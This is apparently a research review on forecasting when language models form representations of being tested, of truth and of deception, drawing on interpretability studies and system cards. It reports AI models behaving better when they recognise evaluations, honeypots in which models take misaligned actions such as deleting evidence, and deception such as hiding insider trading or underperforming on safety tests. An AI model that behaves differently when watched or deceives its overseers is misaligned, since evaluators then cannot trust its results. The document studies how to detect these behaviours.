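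The experiment goes further than detection because the theory predicted the direction of these effects for models that had not yet been trained. However, the susceptibilities had to come from a finished model of the same kind. The result is also not very surprising, since anyone who knew that induction heads continue repeated sequences would expect a network to have fewer of them if its training ignored such sequences.

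Their other experiment is a better test because the outcome is harder to guess. Small transformers had to judge whether a string of parentheses was correctly nested. Every string in the training set was either correctly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could get a perfect score by checking the nesting or by counting. A network's answers on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers but are wrongly nested, show which rule it has learned. Both rules have the same loss on the training data, so the theory favours the one with the lower λ.

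The susceptibilities indicated that "almost nested" strings, correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, would raise λ for the nesting rule. Adding more of them should therefore push networks towards counting, even though one might expect near misses to teach the nesting rule. Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on each dataset and tested them on the revealing strings, where networks that check nesting score near 1 and networks that count parentheses score near 0.

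| Training data | Average score on the revealing strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

All 100 networks trained with extra almost-nested strings learned to count. The third dataset contained more strings with nearly equal numbers of each parenthesis, which were supposed to move networks towards nesting by raising λ for the counting rule. The networks did move towards nesting, but λ fell for both rules, and fell more for nesting. So the method correctly predicted the shift but was wrong about the mechanism. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for a formula that assumes small ones.

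Results on the original dataset also show a gap between the theory and real training. With 200,000 examples, a Bayesian learner would favour the simpler rule by about 200,000 to 1 if the two rules had equal losses and their λ values differed by just 1. The trained networks split between the two rules, depending partly on the random seed. Unless the two λ values were nearly equal, the theory predicts only a tendency here, not the outcome of a particular run.

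This matters for safety because two models with the same test scores can behave differently on new inputs. Wang and Murfet hope that developers could eventually use patterning to make undesirable solutions more complex, and so less likely to form. The language model in their experiments had only 3 million parameters.

### A warning signal that needs no labels

*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) proposes a signal that uses only the activations. It comes from a small side model designed to divide the activations into clusters without affecting the network's training. All the cluster centres start at the average activation. The side model also has a precision β, and 1/β is the expected variance within one cluster.

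Keeping the centres together is stable as long as a single cluster is wide enough to account for the data. Yang shows that this stops being true when

β × (variance of the activations along their widest direction) > 1

Beyond that point, moving the centres apart improves the fit, so they split. This split is a bifurcation. If the variance along the widest direction is 4, the threshold for β is 0.25. Yang treats the crossing as the moment the network first has structure that the side model can divide into clusters.

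One test used grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later learns the general rule. Yang trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, the clock arithmetic that Nanda and others had studied. The signal crossed its threshold at about step 37, and the network generalised at about step 8,900. But the signal crossed just as early in the three runs without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), none of which had generalised after 50,000 steps, so the early crossing did not show which runs would generalise. The runs without weight decay also ended with a higher ratio than the runs that generalised.

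All 15 runs in the main comparison crossed the threshold within 60 steps, so the crossing doesn't distinguish networks that will generalise from those that won't. Yang interprets it as the point at which a network becomes able to generalise, and uses the weight decay to estimate how long generalisation will then take. The delay grew from 8,900 steps at a weight decay of 1.0 to about 147,000 at 0.1. This relation could be useful in similar runs, but the developer chooses the weight decay before training. Yang fitted the curve relating delay to weight decay to these same runs, and at a weight decay of 0.2 it gives a delay about a quarter too short.

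The signal has a more basic problem in language models. In the middle of Pythia-160M, the activations vary about 380 times as much along their widest direction as along an average one, so the side model starts beyond the threshold and there is no crossing to observe. Yang instead measured the onset while training a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the finished Pythia model. The "feature lottery" of the title therefore happens in the autoencoder, after the language model's training has ended.

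In that setting, early measurements did help predict the outcome. For each feature in the dictionary, Yang took the 100 tokens that activate it most and calculated its purity, the share of those tokens belonging to the most common part of speech. Purity after 5% of the autoencoder's training had a rank correlation of 0.41 with final purity. The tenth of features with the highest early purity ended with an average of 0.82, and the tenth with the lowest ended with 0.47. Random tokens would give 0.22. This early ranking could save time when training autoencoders, although it requires tokens labeled by part of speech.

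Yang also tested the ratio as a general health check on image networks. In one comparison, the ratio diverged from that of a normal run about eight epochs (passes through the data) before the network's accuracy did. However, each condition had only one run, Yang chose the thresholds after seeing the results, and one of the two networks whose ratio diverged early turned out better than normal. An unusual ratio would give a developer reason to inspect a run, but the developer couldn't determine from it whether anything was wrong.

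### Breakthroughs hidden in a smooth loss curve

A language model's overall loss usually falls smoothly, with no visible transitions. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that this average hides many sudden gains in single skills, as it does in the quantization model.

To separate the skills, they split the loss by token and also by direction in the space of weights. When a training step moves the weights, the contribution of direction *b* to the change in a token's loss is approximately

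(slope of the token's loss along *b*) × (distance the weights moved along *b*)

If a token's loss has a slope of −2 along *b* and the weights move 0.1 in that direction, the movement lowers the loss by 0.2. Adding up these changes over training gives a curve for each token and direction. The method, which Kangaslahti and colleagues call POLCA, also corrects for curvature. It uses the directions in which the loss has the highest curvature at checkpoints spread through the run. It then groups tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

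The researchers first applied POLCA to a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. One skill in this task is carrying. In 457 + 268, for example, the units add up to 15, so the model has to carry a 1 to the tens. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves recovered the position of the digit, but in the group with the highest share of carries, only 51% of the tokens involved one. POLCA found a group with 97%, without the researchers having to specify carrying as a skill in advance.

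In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the groups mostly reflected grammar. One group contained places where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France". The researchers kept only directions that had at least one group with a simple grammatical label, so they may have missed groups based on meaning.

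The evidence that these changes are sudden is weaker. In the addition model, 35.5% of POLCA's groups had a "hidden breakthrough" after the overall loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups from ordinary loss curves. But a breakthrough is defined as the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a gradual curve has such a point. The 35.5% figure is therefore evidence that many groups improved late, but not that they improved abruptly. The result also depends on which directions are used. With random directions, only 3% of groups had a late breakthrough, although the best group was still 90% carries.

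POLCA is also retrospective. It takes directions from checkpoints throughout the run and discards those along which the loss doesn't fall between the first checkpoint and the last. Someone could apply a version of it to the completed part of an ongoing run, but Kangaslahti and colleagues did not test this.

### Will there be a transition, and will anyone recognise it?

It is unclear whether safety-relevant concepts form in transitions. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be more gradual, with brief pauses between them. The founders of developmental interpretability claimed only that enough of what a network learns arises in transitions to make them a good way to organise research. A dangerous capability could therefore develop without a transition, so a smooth λ curve would not be evidence of safety.

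A developer who regularly tests for a concept can see gradual changes in it coming, which makes them less dangerous than sudden ones. Without such a test, a slow change can go unnoticed as easily as a fast one, and even a good behavioural test can miss a representation that the model's outputs don't yet reflect. Some researchers who are otherwise enthusiastic about singular learning theory would give transitions a smaller role. They think the theory would be most useful for explaining how networks generalise, which would matter whether or not learning is sudden.

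Even a clear transition doesn't show what has formed. λ rises in much the same way whether the model has learned common phrases or how to recognise a test. All of these experiments relied on other information to identify the structures, such as earlier work on induction heads or labels for carrying and parts of speech. Susceptibilities and POLCA partly solve this problem by connecting a change to particular tokens that a person can read. To study evaluation awareness, a developer could collect test prompts and similar ordinary requests, then track whether their susceptibilities diverge during training, although a divergence might reflect only the prompts' format.

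The most practical objection is that these measurements can take more compute than the training itself. Training the 3-million-parameter model took the equivalent of about 15 million forward passes, each of which runs one sample through the network. Measuring susceptibilities at a single checkpoint took about 40 million, nearly three times as many. The induction experiment took 7.7 billion, about 500 times as many as training.

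Wang and Murfet reply that measurement takes a smaller share of training compute as models grow. Developers train larger models on more data, so training compute grows roughly with the square of the model's size, while the compute needed to measure one checkpoint on a fixed sample grows only in proportion to size. By that reckoning, measuring one checkpoint of a model 1,000 times larger would take about 0.3% of its training compute. A larger model has more heads to measure, which would raise the figure, but a lab could probably still check a few dozen checkpoints.

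The same argument doesn't apply to the induction experiment, which needed susceptibilities for a large share of the training tokens. If the number of tokens grows along with the model, the compute needed to measure them grows as fast as the compute needed for training, and the ratio stays near 500. Wang and Murfet suggest training a second model to predict the susceptibilities, or adjusting the data only during the short periods when a structure is forming. POLCA has a similar problem because it needs frequent checkpoints and compute-heavy calculations of curvature, although Kangaslahti and colleagues think directions that take less compute to find would work nearly as well.

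## When and where does a model come to represent that it is being tested?

Researchers measure evaluation awareness by probing a model's activations, counting how often the model mentions unprompted that it may be in a test, or asking it afterwards whether a conversation was a test. These methods often give different results, so anyone forecasting when evaluation awareness will appear has to specify which one they are using.

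### A direction built from 16 pairs of prompts

Heidari and colleagues built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts used in an earlier study by Hua and others. Both prompts in a pair contain the same task, but one presents it as ordinary use ("You are talking to a real user:") and the other as a test ("You are talking to an AI evaluator:"). To get the probe's direction at each layer, the researchers subtracted one prompt's last-token activations from the other's and averaged the 16 differences.

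They tested the direction on realistic prompts: 100 questions from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, and 100 messages from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in all six models, which have 7 to 49 billion parameters.

Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores inflates them somewhat, but with 100 prompts of each kind, sampling noise alone would rarely push even the best of 60 layers above 0.65. A more serious problem is that MASK questions and WildChat messages also differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues reply that their pairs hold style constant, which should keep style out of the direction, and that random directions did not produce the same separation. They also cite Devbunova's 2026 warning that probes for evaluation awareness may respond to a prompt's format.

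At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5. At those layers, the benchmark questions scored as more like ordinary use than the real conversations did, which is hard to reconcile with a single concept shared across the whole network.

The best layer also varied. In five of the models, the score peaked between the middle and the end of the network. In Nemotron, the 49-billion-parameter model, it was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance after that. When the researchers averaged over all the tokens of a prompt instead of reading only the last one, Nemotron's middle layers separated the prompts too. A forecast of where a probe will find this representation therefore has to specify a token position as well as a layer.

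### What each stage of training changes

The two Olmo 3 models have public checkpoints from the end of pretraining (the base model) and from three later stages. These stages are supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, which produces the "Think" model.

The direction already separated tests from ordinary prompts in the base models. The separation improved after supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same. Heidari and colleagues also measured the cosines between directions from different checkpoints, which would be near 0 for random directions. The directions from the three later checkpoints had cosines of at least 0.998 with each other (at most 4 degrees apart). Their cosines with the base model's direction were 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model (about 44 degrees)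 and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter model (about 34 degrees). A developer would probably have to rebuild a probe after supervised fine-tuning but could keep it for later stages.

The researchers detected the separation at four points but did not forecast it. They did not probe any checkpoints within pretraining, so they can say only that it formed before pretraining ended.

They also had GPT-5.4 read 3,000 answers from each checkpoint and score each from 0 (no sign that the model thinks it is in a test) to 3. These are the shares that scored above zero, nearly all of them a weak or ambiguous 1 after fine-tuning:

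| Checkpoint | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, looked more closely at when these mentions begin. They gave checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model 444 harmful or adversarial requests, sampled eight answers to each, and had another model check the reasoning for any mention of a test. Five of the checkpoints came from pretraining, starting with the random weights. Even at the last of these five, only about 1.2% of the chains of thought mentioned a test. But the share of answers with properly formatted reasoning rose from 0% to 68% over the same period, so an early checkpoint could hardly have mentioned a test in its reasoning, even if it represented that it was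 being tested.

Mentions of being tested were frequent throughout supervised fine-tuning and fell sharply at the DPO checkpoint. They then grew about 1.5-fold on average across five benchmarks during reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. Since mentions declined slightly over the fine-tuning checkpoints, the initial jump must have come very early in fine-tuning. cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, a re-run of the first 100 fine-tuning steps with a checkpoint every 25 steps, should make it possible to locate that jump.

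Olmo 3 was probably imitating the example answers in its fine-tuning data. DeepSeek-R1, another company's reasoning model, wrote those answers, and 21% of its answers to a set of 6,735 safety prompts mention that the prompt might be a test. Bharadwaj and Kirk counted these mentions after fine-tuning, but anyone with the data could have counted them beforehand and predicted that Olmo 3 would start to make them.

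The same method would have given the wrong answer for DPO. For the same prompts, 8% of the preferred answers mention a test, compared with 1.6% of the rejected ones. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that mentions fell because 8% is still well below 21%. A commenter on their post replied that DPO pushes a model towards whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, so mentions should have become more common, and nobody has explained why they fell instead.

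Heidari and colleagues found no such drop in the 32-billion-parameter model, perhaps because they used different prompts. Their direction also barely moved during DPO. If both results are right, a model can become much less likely to mention a test while its representation of tests stays almost the same.

### Probe scores don't predict mentions

If the probe measured whether a model had recognised a test, we would expect the model to mention being tested more often on prompts that the probe scores as more test-like. Heidari and colleagues checked this on 1,000 MASK questions and found almost no relationship between the probe's scores and these mentions. The strongest rank correlation at any layer of any model was below 0.19, and in four of the six models the best layer did no better than random directions.

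Yet steering along the direction changed what models wrote. In Qwen3-8B, pushing the activations towards the test side raised the average mention score by up to 1.5 points on the three-point scale. In the final Olmo models, the largest increases were about 0.7 points for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger. The effect grew through the stages of training in the smaller Olmo but was strongest in the base model of the larger one.

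In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) sought a better label than mentions for whether a model has recognised a test. A benchmark question is a test by origin, but the model may treat it as an ordinary request. A mention shows that the model has recognised a test, but a model can also recognise one without mentioning it. So they built a model organism, which is a model trained to have a property that researchers want to study.

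The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a fictional X100 model series. In these documents, X100 models add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. A second round of training taught Qwen to keep adding the sign but to stop discussing tests in its reasoning. The sign then serves as a label for whether the model takes each prompt to be a test.

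The label seems to measure roughly what it should, since the sign appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every dataset when the system prompt said that the interaction was not an evaluation. However, the label is better evidence of whether the model recognises exam questions than of whether it recognises safety tests. The model added the sign to 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but to only 5% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that safety researchers use.

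Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from the activations just before the model starts to reason. They used the direction from Hua's 16 pairs, nine other linear probes, and the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely later.

| Prompts | 16-pair direction | Best linear probe | Best Jacobian Lens readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
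| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Triggers | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Median AUROC | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The BBH figures are misleading because those prompts begin with "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.97. Without BBH, the 16-pair direction is no better than guessing. All four probes built from contrasting prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. Selection also inflates the better results, since the researchers picked the best of ten probes and the best of 22 readouts on these same prompts.

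The 16 pairs are those that gave Heidari and colleagues an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. The results probably differ because Heidari's team separated benchmark questions from conversations, while Donnelly's team separated prompts within one dataset according to how the model had treated them. A safety team needs to make the second kind of distinction, which is much harder.

In this model too, adding the direction changed how often the sign appeared, even though the direction couldn't predict the sign. Adding it raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5% to 41%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2%. One possible reason is that the 16 pairs state outright who the model is talking to. The direction may therefore represent being told about a test, which would explain why adding it affects the output. The model may use something else when it infers a test from the wording of a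 question. Another possible reason is that the researchers fitted the probes to the original model, and the extra training then changed the relevant patterns.

### Does it grow predictably with size?

A trend across model sizes would let developers forecast evaluation awareness in a model they haven't yet trained. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) report that the evaluation-awareness signal follows a power law in model size, across models from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They built a direction for each layer from contrasting prompts, tested it on 400 other prompts, and used the result from each model's best layer.

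The paper fits this curve to existing models, but doesn't give its exponent or use it to predict the result for a model left out of the fit. It would have been easy to fit the curve to the smaller models, write down a prediction for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and then measure that model.

The choice of models also favours the trend. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded the Qwen family, whose scores did not rise with size, because earlier work had found benchmark questions in its training data. That may be a good reason, but a forecaster wouldn't know in advance which families to exclude. Chaudhary and colleagues count 15 models but name only ten outside the Qwen family. Of the four remaining families, only Gemma has more than two sizes.

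Their measure is the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 in either direction. A probe with an AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as one with 0.7, even though the 0.3 probe tends to label tests as ordinary use. The distance also can't exceed 0.5, so a rising power law must break down at some model size.

They report that the best layers tend to be in the early to middle part of the network, except in the largest Gemma model, which peaked at layer 3. Heidari and colleagues found most of their peaks between the middle and the end. The two teams used different models, prompts and methods of reading the activations, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither gives forecasters a reliable rule for predicting the layer.

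The prompt template, the standard text that surrounds a user's message, also mattered. Chaudhary and colleagues tried three templates on one 20-billion-parameter model, and the default gave a much higher peak than the other two. The effect of changing the template could easily be mistaken for a change in the model.

### Frontier models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports which of the model's internal features became more active between an early post-training snapshot and the final model. Anthropic identified the features by training a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one snapshot. On tests designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, several of the largest increases were in features related to fakery, including features for false or suspicious content, fiction, and machine-generated text. Another of the largest increases was in a feature for discussions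 of AI safety and the online communities that follow it. Features changed very little on ordinary pretraining-style documents.

None of these features clearly represents being tested. They might just respond to implausible stories, which many of these tests are. To find out whether the features influence behaviour, Anthropic suppressed them by steering the model in the opposite direction. It did the same with six related features and four directions from contrasting prompts.

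| Test | Answers that mention a test, before suppression | Misaligned actions before | Highest rate after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

A honeypot is an invented situation in which the model could do something wrong, such as deleting evidence, and apparently get away with it. In the honeypot test, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention being tested less often, but only some of these suppressions led to misaligned actions. Suppressing ten random features of the same strength led to no misaligned actions, so the effect doesn't come from disrupting the model in general. Even the highest rate of misaligned actions was below the rate of about 11% for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, without steering. Anthropic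 concludes that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests and partly for other reasons.

Anthropic also checked whether the features matter without steering. It ran an earlier snapshot on the honeypots 1,000 times and looked at the answers that didn't mention a test. The features distinguished good behaviour from bad slightly better than chance, and they explain only a small part of why the model's behaviour varies between answers.

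Anthropic doesn't claim to have predicted any of this. It suspects that mentions increased because it had expanded its safety training to cover situations similar to some of the tests. The honeypots closely resemble scenarios from that training. If this training is the cause, a developer could have predicted the increase from the training plan, much as one could have predicted Olmo 3's mentions from its fine-tuning data.

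Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that the cause is more general than a few badly designed training environments. He notes that mentions of being tested rose during Claude Opus 4.5's training to about the level of Sonnet 4.5, even though Anthropic had changed its training procedure. He also cites his team's research on training models not to scheme. Given the results for Olmo 3 and the Claude models, it is reasonable to guess that mentions will rise late in the next model's training. The size of the rise is much harder to guess, because even within Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, mentions grew 1.5-fold on average but 2- to 2.5-fold on one of the five benchmarks.

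How often a model mentions being tested is a poor guide to how well it can recognise tests. When the UK AI Security Institute tested a snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. But when asked which situations were tests, it did no better than earlier models. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the opposite pattern, according to figures from the institute that Donnelly and colleagues cite. When asked afterwards, it identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, while its rate of unprompted mentions was 2.3%, down from 11.0%.

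Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested in about 6% of the transcripts from an automated audit, mostly in the most extreme scenarios. The figure for Sonnet 4.5 was about 13%, but Anthropic has since changed the scenarios and the model that runs the audit, so the lower figure isn't evidence of a decline. Anthropic describes such mentions as significantly more common than in its earlier models. It also says that Sonnet 5's internal representations seem largely to distinguish tests from real use, and that the effects on behaviour have been modest so far.

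Other evidence on behaviour is mixed. Hobbhahn reports in a talk that removing evaluation awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common, and inserting it made such behaviour rarer. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study of open reasoning models by Knecht and others, in which inserting or removing statements of evaluation awareness had little effect on the answers. Even so, evaluation awareness can have serious practical consequences. Heidari and colleagues note that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one Anthropic model because it mentioned being tested so often.

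### An early attempt at a forecast

Little of this evidence existed in 2023, when Berglund and colleagues published *Taken out of context*. They thought situational awareness might emerge unexpectedly as models grew, and proposed to anticipate it by measuring out-of-context reasoning, an ability that it requires. A model reasons out of context when it uses facts from its training that the prompt doesn't mention. Their Pangolin experiment tested this ability. A model that had read descriptions of how developers test AI systems would need the same ability to apply those descriptions to its own situation.

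Donnelly's model organism is in effect a much larger version of that experiment. The documents describe how X100 models behave, and the model has to apply the rule to itself. After this first stage of training, it could add the section sign when it classified a prompt as a test. It did so more reliably when the system prompt identified it as an X100, so it still relied partly on the prompt to connect the description to itself.

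Berglund and colleagues measured how this ability grows with model size, but they did not predict at what size or date situational awareness would follow, so there is no forecast to check. The ability may also matter less than it seemed, because the model organism relied heavily on the format of exam questions.

### What could have been forecast

Whether a representation would form is the easiest of the four questions. Exam papers and ordinary conversation differ in ways that help a network predict text, so a trained model will probably separate them to some extent. Heidari and colleagues found this separation in all six models they examined. A correct forecast is weak evidence for a theory, however, because someone with no theory would make the same forecast. The more interesting forecast is that a model will infer, from inside a conversation, that it is the one being tested. Nobody can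 yet score that forecast reliably, because the best detector of the model organism's section sign had a median AUROC of only 0.72.

A developer who read Olmo 3's fine-tuning data could have predicted that the model would mention being tested, and could now expect such mentions to increase during reinforcement learning. The drop at DPO would have been a surprise. The evidence on the representation itself shows only that it was present in two models by the end of pretraining, which is too little to test any theory of when it forms.

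No theory has predicted the representation's location better than the obvious guess of halfway up the network, which would have been roughly right for some models but badly wrong for Nemotron and the largest Gemma.

The effect on behaviour was the least predictable. When Anthropic suppressed the same set of directions in the same model, the model took misaligned actions in up to 9% of cases on one test and in none on another. Anthropic could learn this only by intervening in a trained model.

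## When do representations of truth and deception form?

A partial theory explains why a representation of truth forms and what has to come before it. Researchers had found that a linear probe can separate true statements from false ones in many language models, and that one direction often works across topics. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues asked why training to predict text would produce such a direction in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025). Their theory covers how a model represents whether a statement is true, which is only part of what it would need to represent about a lie.

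### Why it helps to track truth

Their explanation is that false statements tend to appear together. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also claim that the Earth is flat, so a network that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second. This resembles an older idea that models learn different personas, some truthful and some not.

To check this on real text, Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were labelled certainly false. If these were scattered at random, both events would be false in 0.044% of pairs from the same article, but the actual figure was 0.09%. This is fairly weak support, because "false" in this kind of annotation usually means that the article presents the event as not having happened, so a true sentence such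 as "The talks did not take place" can describe an event labelled false.

They then built artificial data in which truth was the only thing to track. Each example has a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A network that knows the facts but ignores whether the first pair was true can only give the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ. If there are many possible attributes, tracking the truth of the first pair lowers the loss on the last token by

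H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

The entropy of the true/false label is 0.69 nats when half the examples are true, 0.056 when 99% are, and 0.008 when 99.9% are. The benefit of representing truth shrinks as falsehoods become rarer, but disappears only when there are none.

### How a one-layer transformer detects a false statement

In the simplest version of the network, "France's capital" adds a vector for "Paris" to the activations, and the attribute that follows subtracts its own vector. The two vectors cancel if that attribute is "Paris", but if it is "Rome", their difference remains, so the activation vector is longer after a false statement than after a true one.

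A linear probe can't measure a vector's length directly, but transformers rescale their activations to a standard length, a step called layer normalisation. Suppose every vector has one fixed component of 1 and a total length of 1.4 after a true statement and 2 after a false one. Dividing by the length turns the fixed component into 0.71 after a true statement and 0.5 after a false one, so a probe can separate the two with a cutoff of 0.6. The same rescaling enlarges the network's prediction for the second attribute after a true statement, which makes that prediction more confident. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a layer with this structure has a linear truth direction if and only if it includes normalisation.

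The network should memorise facts before it represents truth, because "Rome" can produce a mismatch only once the network has stored Paris as the capital of France. In the main experiment, with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, the network memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, but at that point it still predicted the correct second attribute even when the first was false. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches. It appeared later when falsehoods were rarer, which is expected if networks learn the most useful things first.

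When every example was true, the simplified network with fixed attention still developed a truth direction, but networks that learned where to attend did not. They probably learned to ignore the first pair because that pair is no help when nothing is ever false. A forecast based on the simplified network would have been wrong in this case.

Small transformers trained on short English sentences went through the same two phases. They all memorised facts at about the same rate but differed more in how soon they became less confident after a false statement.

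### What happens in pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. They gave the model a few statements, either all true or all false, followed by one more to complete. They then probed its activations for whether the earlier statements were true.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
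| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

The two measures rose together, and by step 20,000 each had made about three quarters of its eventual gain. In the artificial networks, by contrast, memorisation finished before the truth direction appeared. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap in real models because the training data keeps introducing new facts. They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the truth signal in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. Large models may therefore not use the mechanism that the researchers worked out.

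The predictions about behaviour were more accurate. In Llama 3 8B, the probability of the correct answer was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Steering along the truth direction at layer 11 tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences.

A forecaster could use this theory to predict that a truth representation will form in any large model whose training text contains clustered falsehoods, and that the model's confidence will depend on that representation. Truth directions were already known to exist, so the theory explains their existence after the fact. On timing, it predicts only the order of events, which is blurred in Pythia. It doesn't predict which layer the representation will form in, and the researchers chose layer 11 because a classifier worked best there.

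Probing Llama-3.1-8B before training would not have revealed a representation of truth. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), truth probes on the model with random weights had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour and shape from untrained image networks, but truth depends on facts that a network has to learn.

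Once formed, the truth direction seems to last through post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with two post-trained versions. On six sets of statements, a truth probe from the base model was within four percentage points of the accuracy of each post-trained model's own probe. The refusal direction transferred poorly. Adding the final model's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. A developer could therefore build a truth probe before post-training, but not a reliable tool for controlling refusals. Nobody appears to have made this comparison for deception.

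### From false statements to lies

A truth probe cannot distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, because the same false sentence can be either. In this theory, "truth" means whichever claim appears most often in the training text, so a popular misconception would count as true.

The best-known attempt to detect lying itself is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill and others (2025). They trained a probe on simple factual statements to distinguish instructions to be honest from instructions to be dishonest, then tested it on more realistic cases, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety tests. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports AUROCs above 0.96 in those cases, and Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, cites a figure of 0.999 for Llama-3.3-70B.

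*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* later reported weaker results for the same kind of probe on Gemma-2-9B. The probe's average score on ten datasets was 0.689, and on MASK questions about facts the model knows, it scored 0.374, worse than guessing. A better pair of instructions raised the average to 0.721, and choosing the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results raised it to 0.797. Probes trained directly on a dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore separate the deceptive examples from the honest ones, but apparently not along a single direction that works for every dataset. These specialised probes may also have learned something about a dataset other than deception.

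Kumar found a more basic problem in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models often gave the right answer despite an instruction to lie, so 29 to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive may contain no lie. In the two models where Kumar checked, the probe separated these examples from honest ones as well as it separated real lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. The probe may have detected an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, but it could equally have detected the instruction to lie. In the largest model, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.15 on MASK, which means it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones.

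These results don't help a forecaster predict which layer of a network will be best for detecting deception. Kumar's results are consistent with earlier research suggesting that deception probes work best about two thirds of the way through a network, but only because they are so imprecise. For the largest model, the 95% interval for the best layer runs from 14% to 98% of the network's depth.

Other researchers have tried to give early warning of deception by agents. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) uses 750 honest and 750 deceptive runs to predict from an agent's activations whether it will go on to deceive. It forecasts behavior within a single task, in a model that has already finished training, so it doesn't show when the representation formed. *AgentDecept* (2026) trains separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation. The researchers had few real examples of the last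 two, so they had Gemini 3.8 Flash write some and ran them through GLM-4.7-Flash, the model they were probing. On those examples, the probes learn from GLM's activations while it processes lies that another model wrote.

### Nobody knows which examples are deceptive

To score a detector, researchers need examples they know to be deceptive or honest. They also need such examples to score a forecast, because they have to determine whether a representation of deceptive intent formed. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack suitable examples, because labelling one as strategic deception involves claims about what the model believes and wants.

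Identifying deception in language models has been compared with identifying it in animals. A stick insect misleads predators without doing anything. A dog may whine at the door to be let out to play because whining has worked before. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. Distinguishing the dog's behaviour from the poker player's requires seeing how each responds when the target is obviously sceptical. A single transcript of a language model saying something false doesn't show how the model would respond in that situation.

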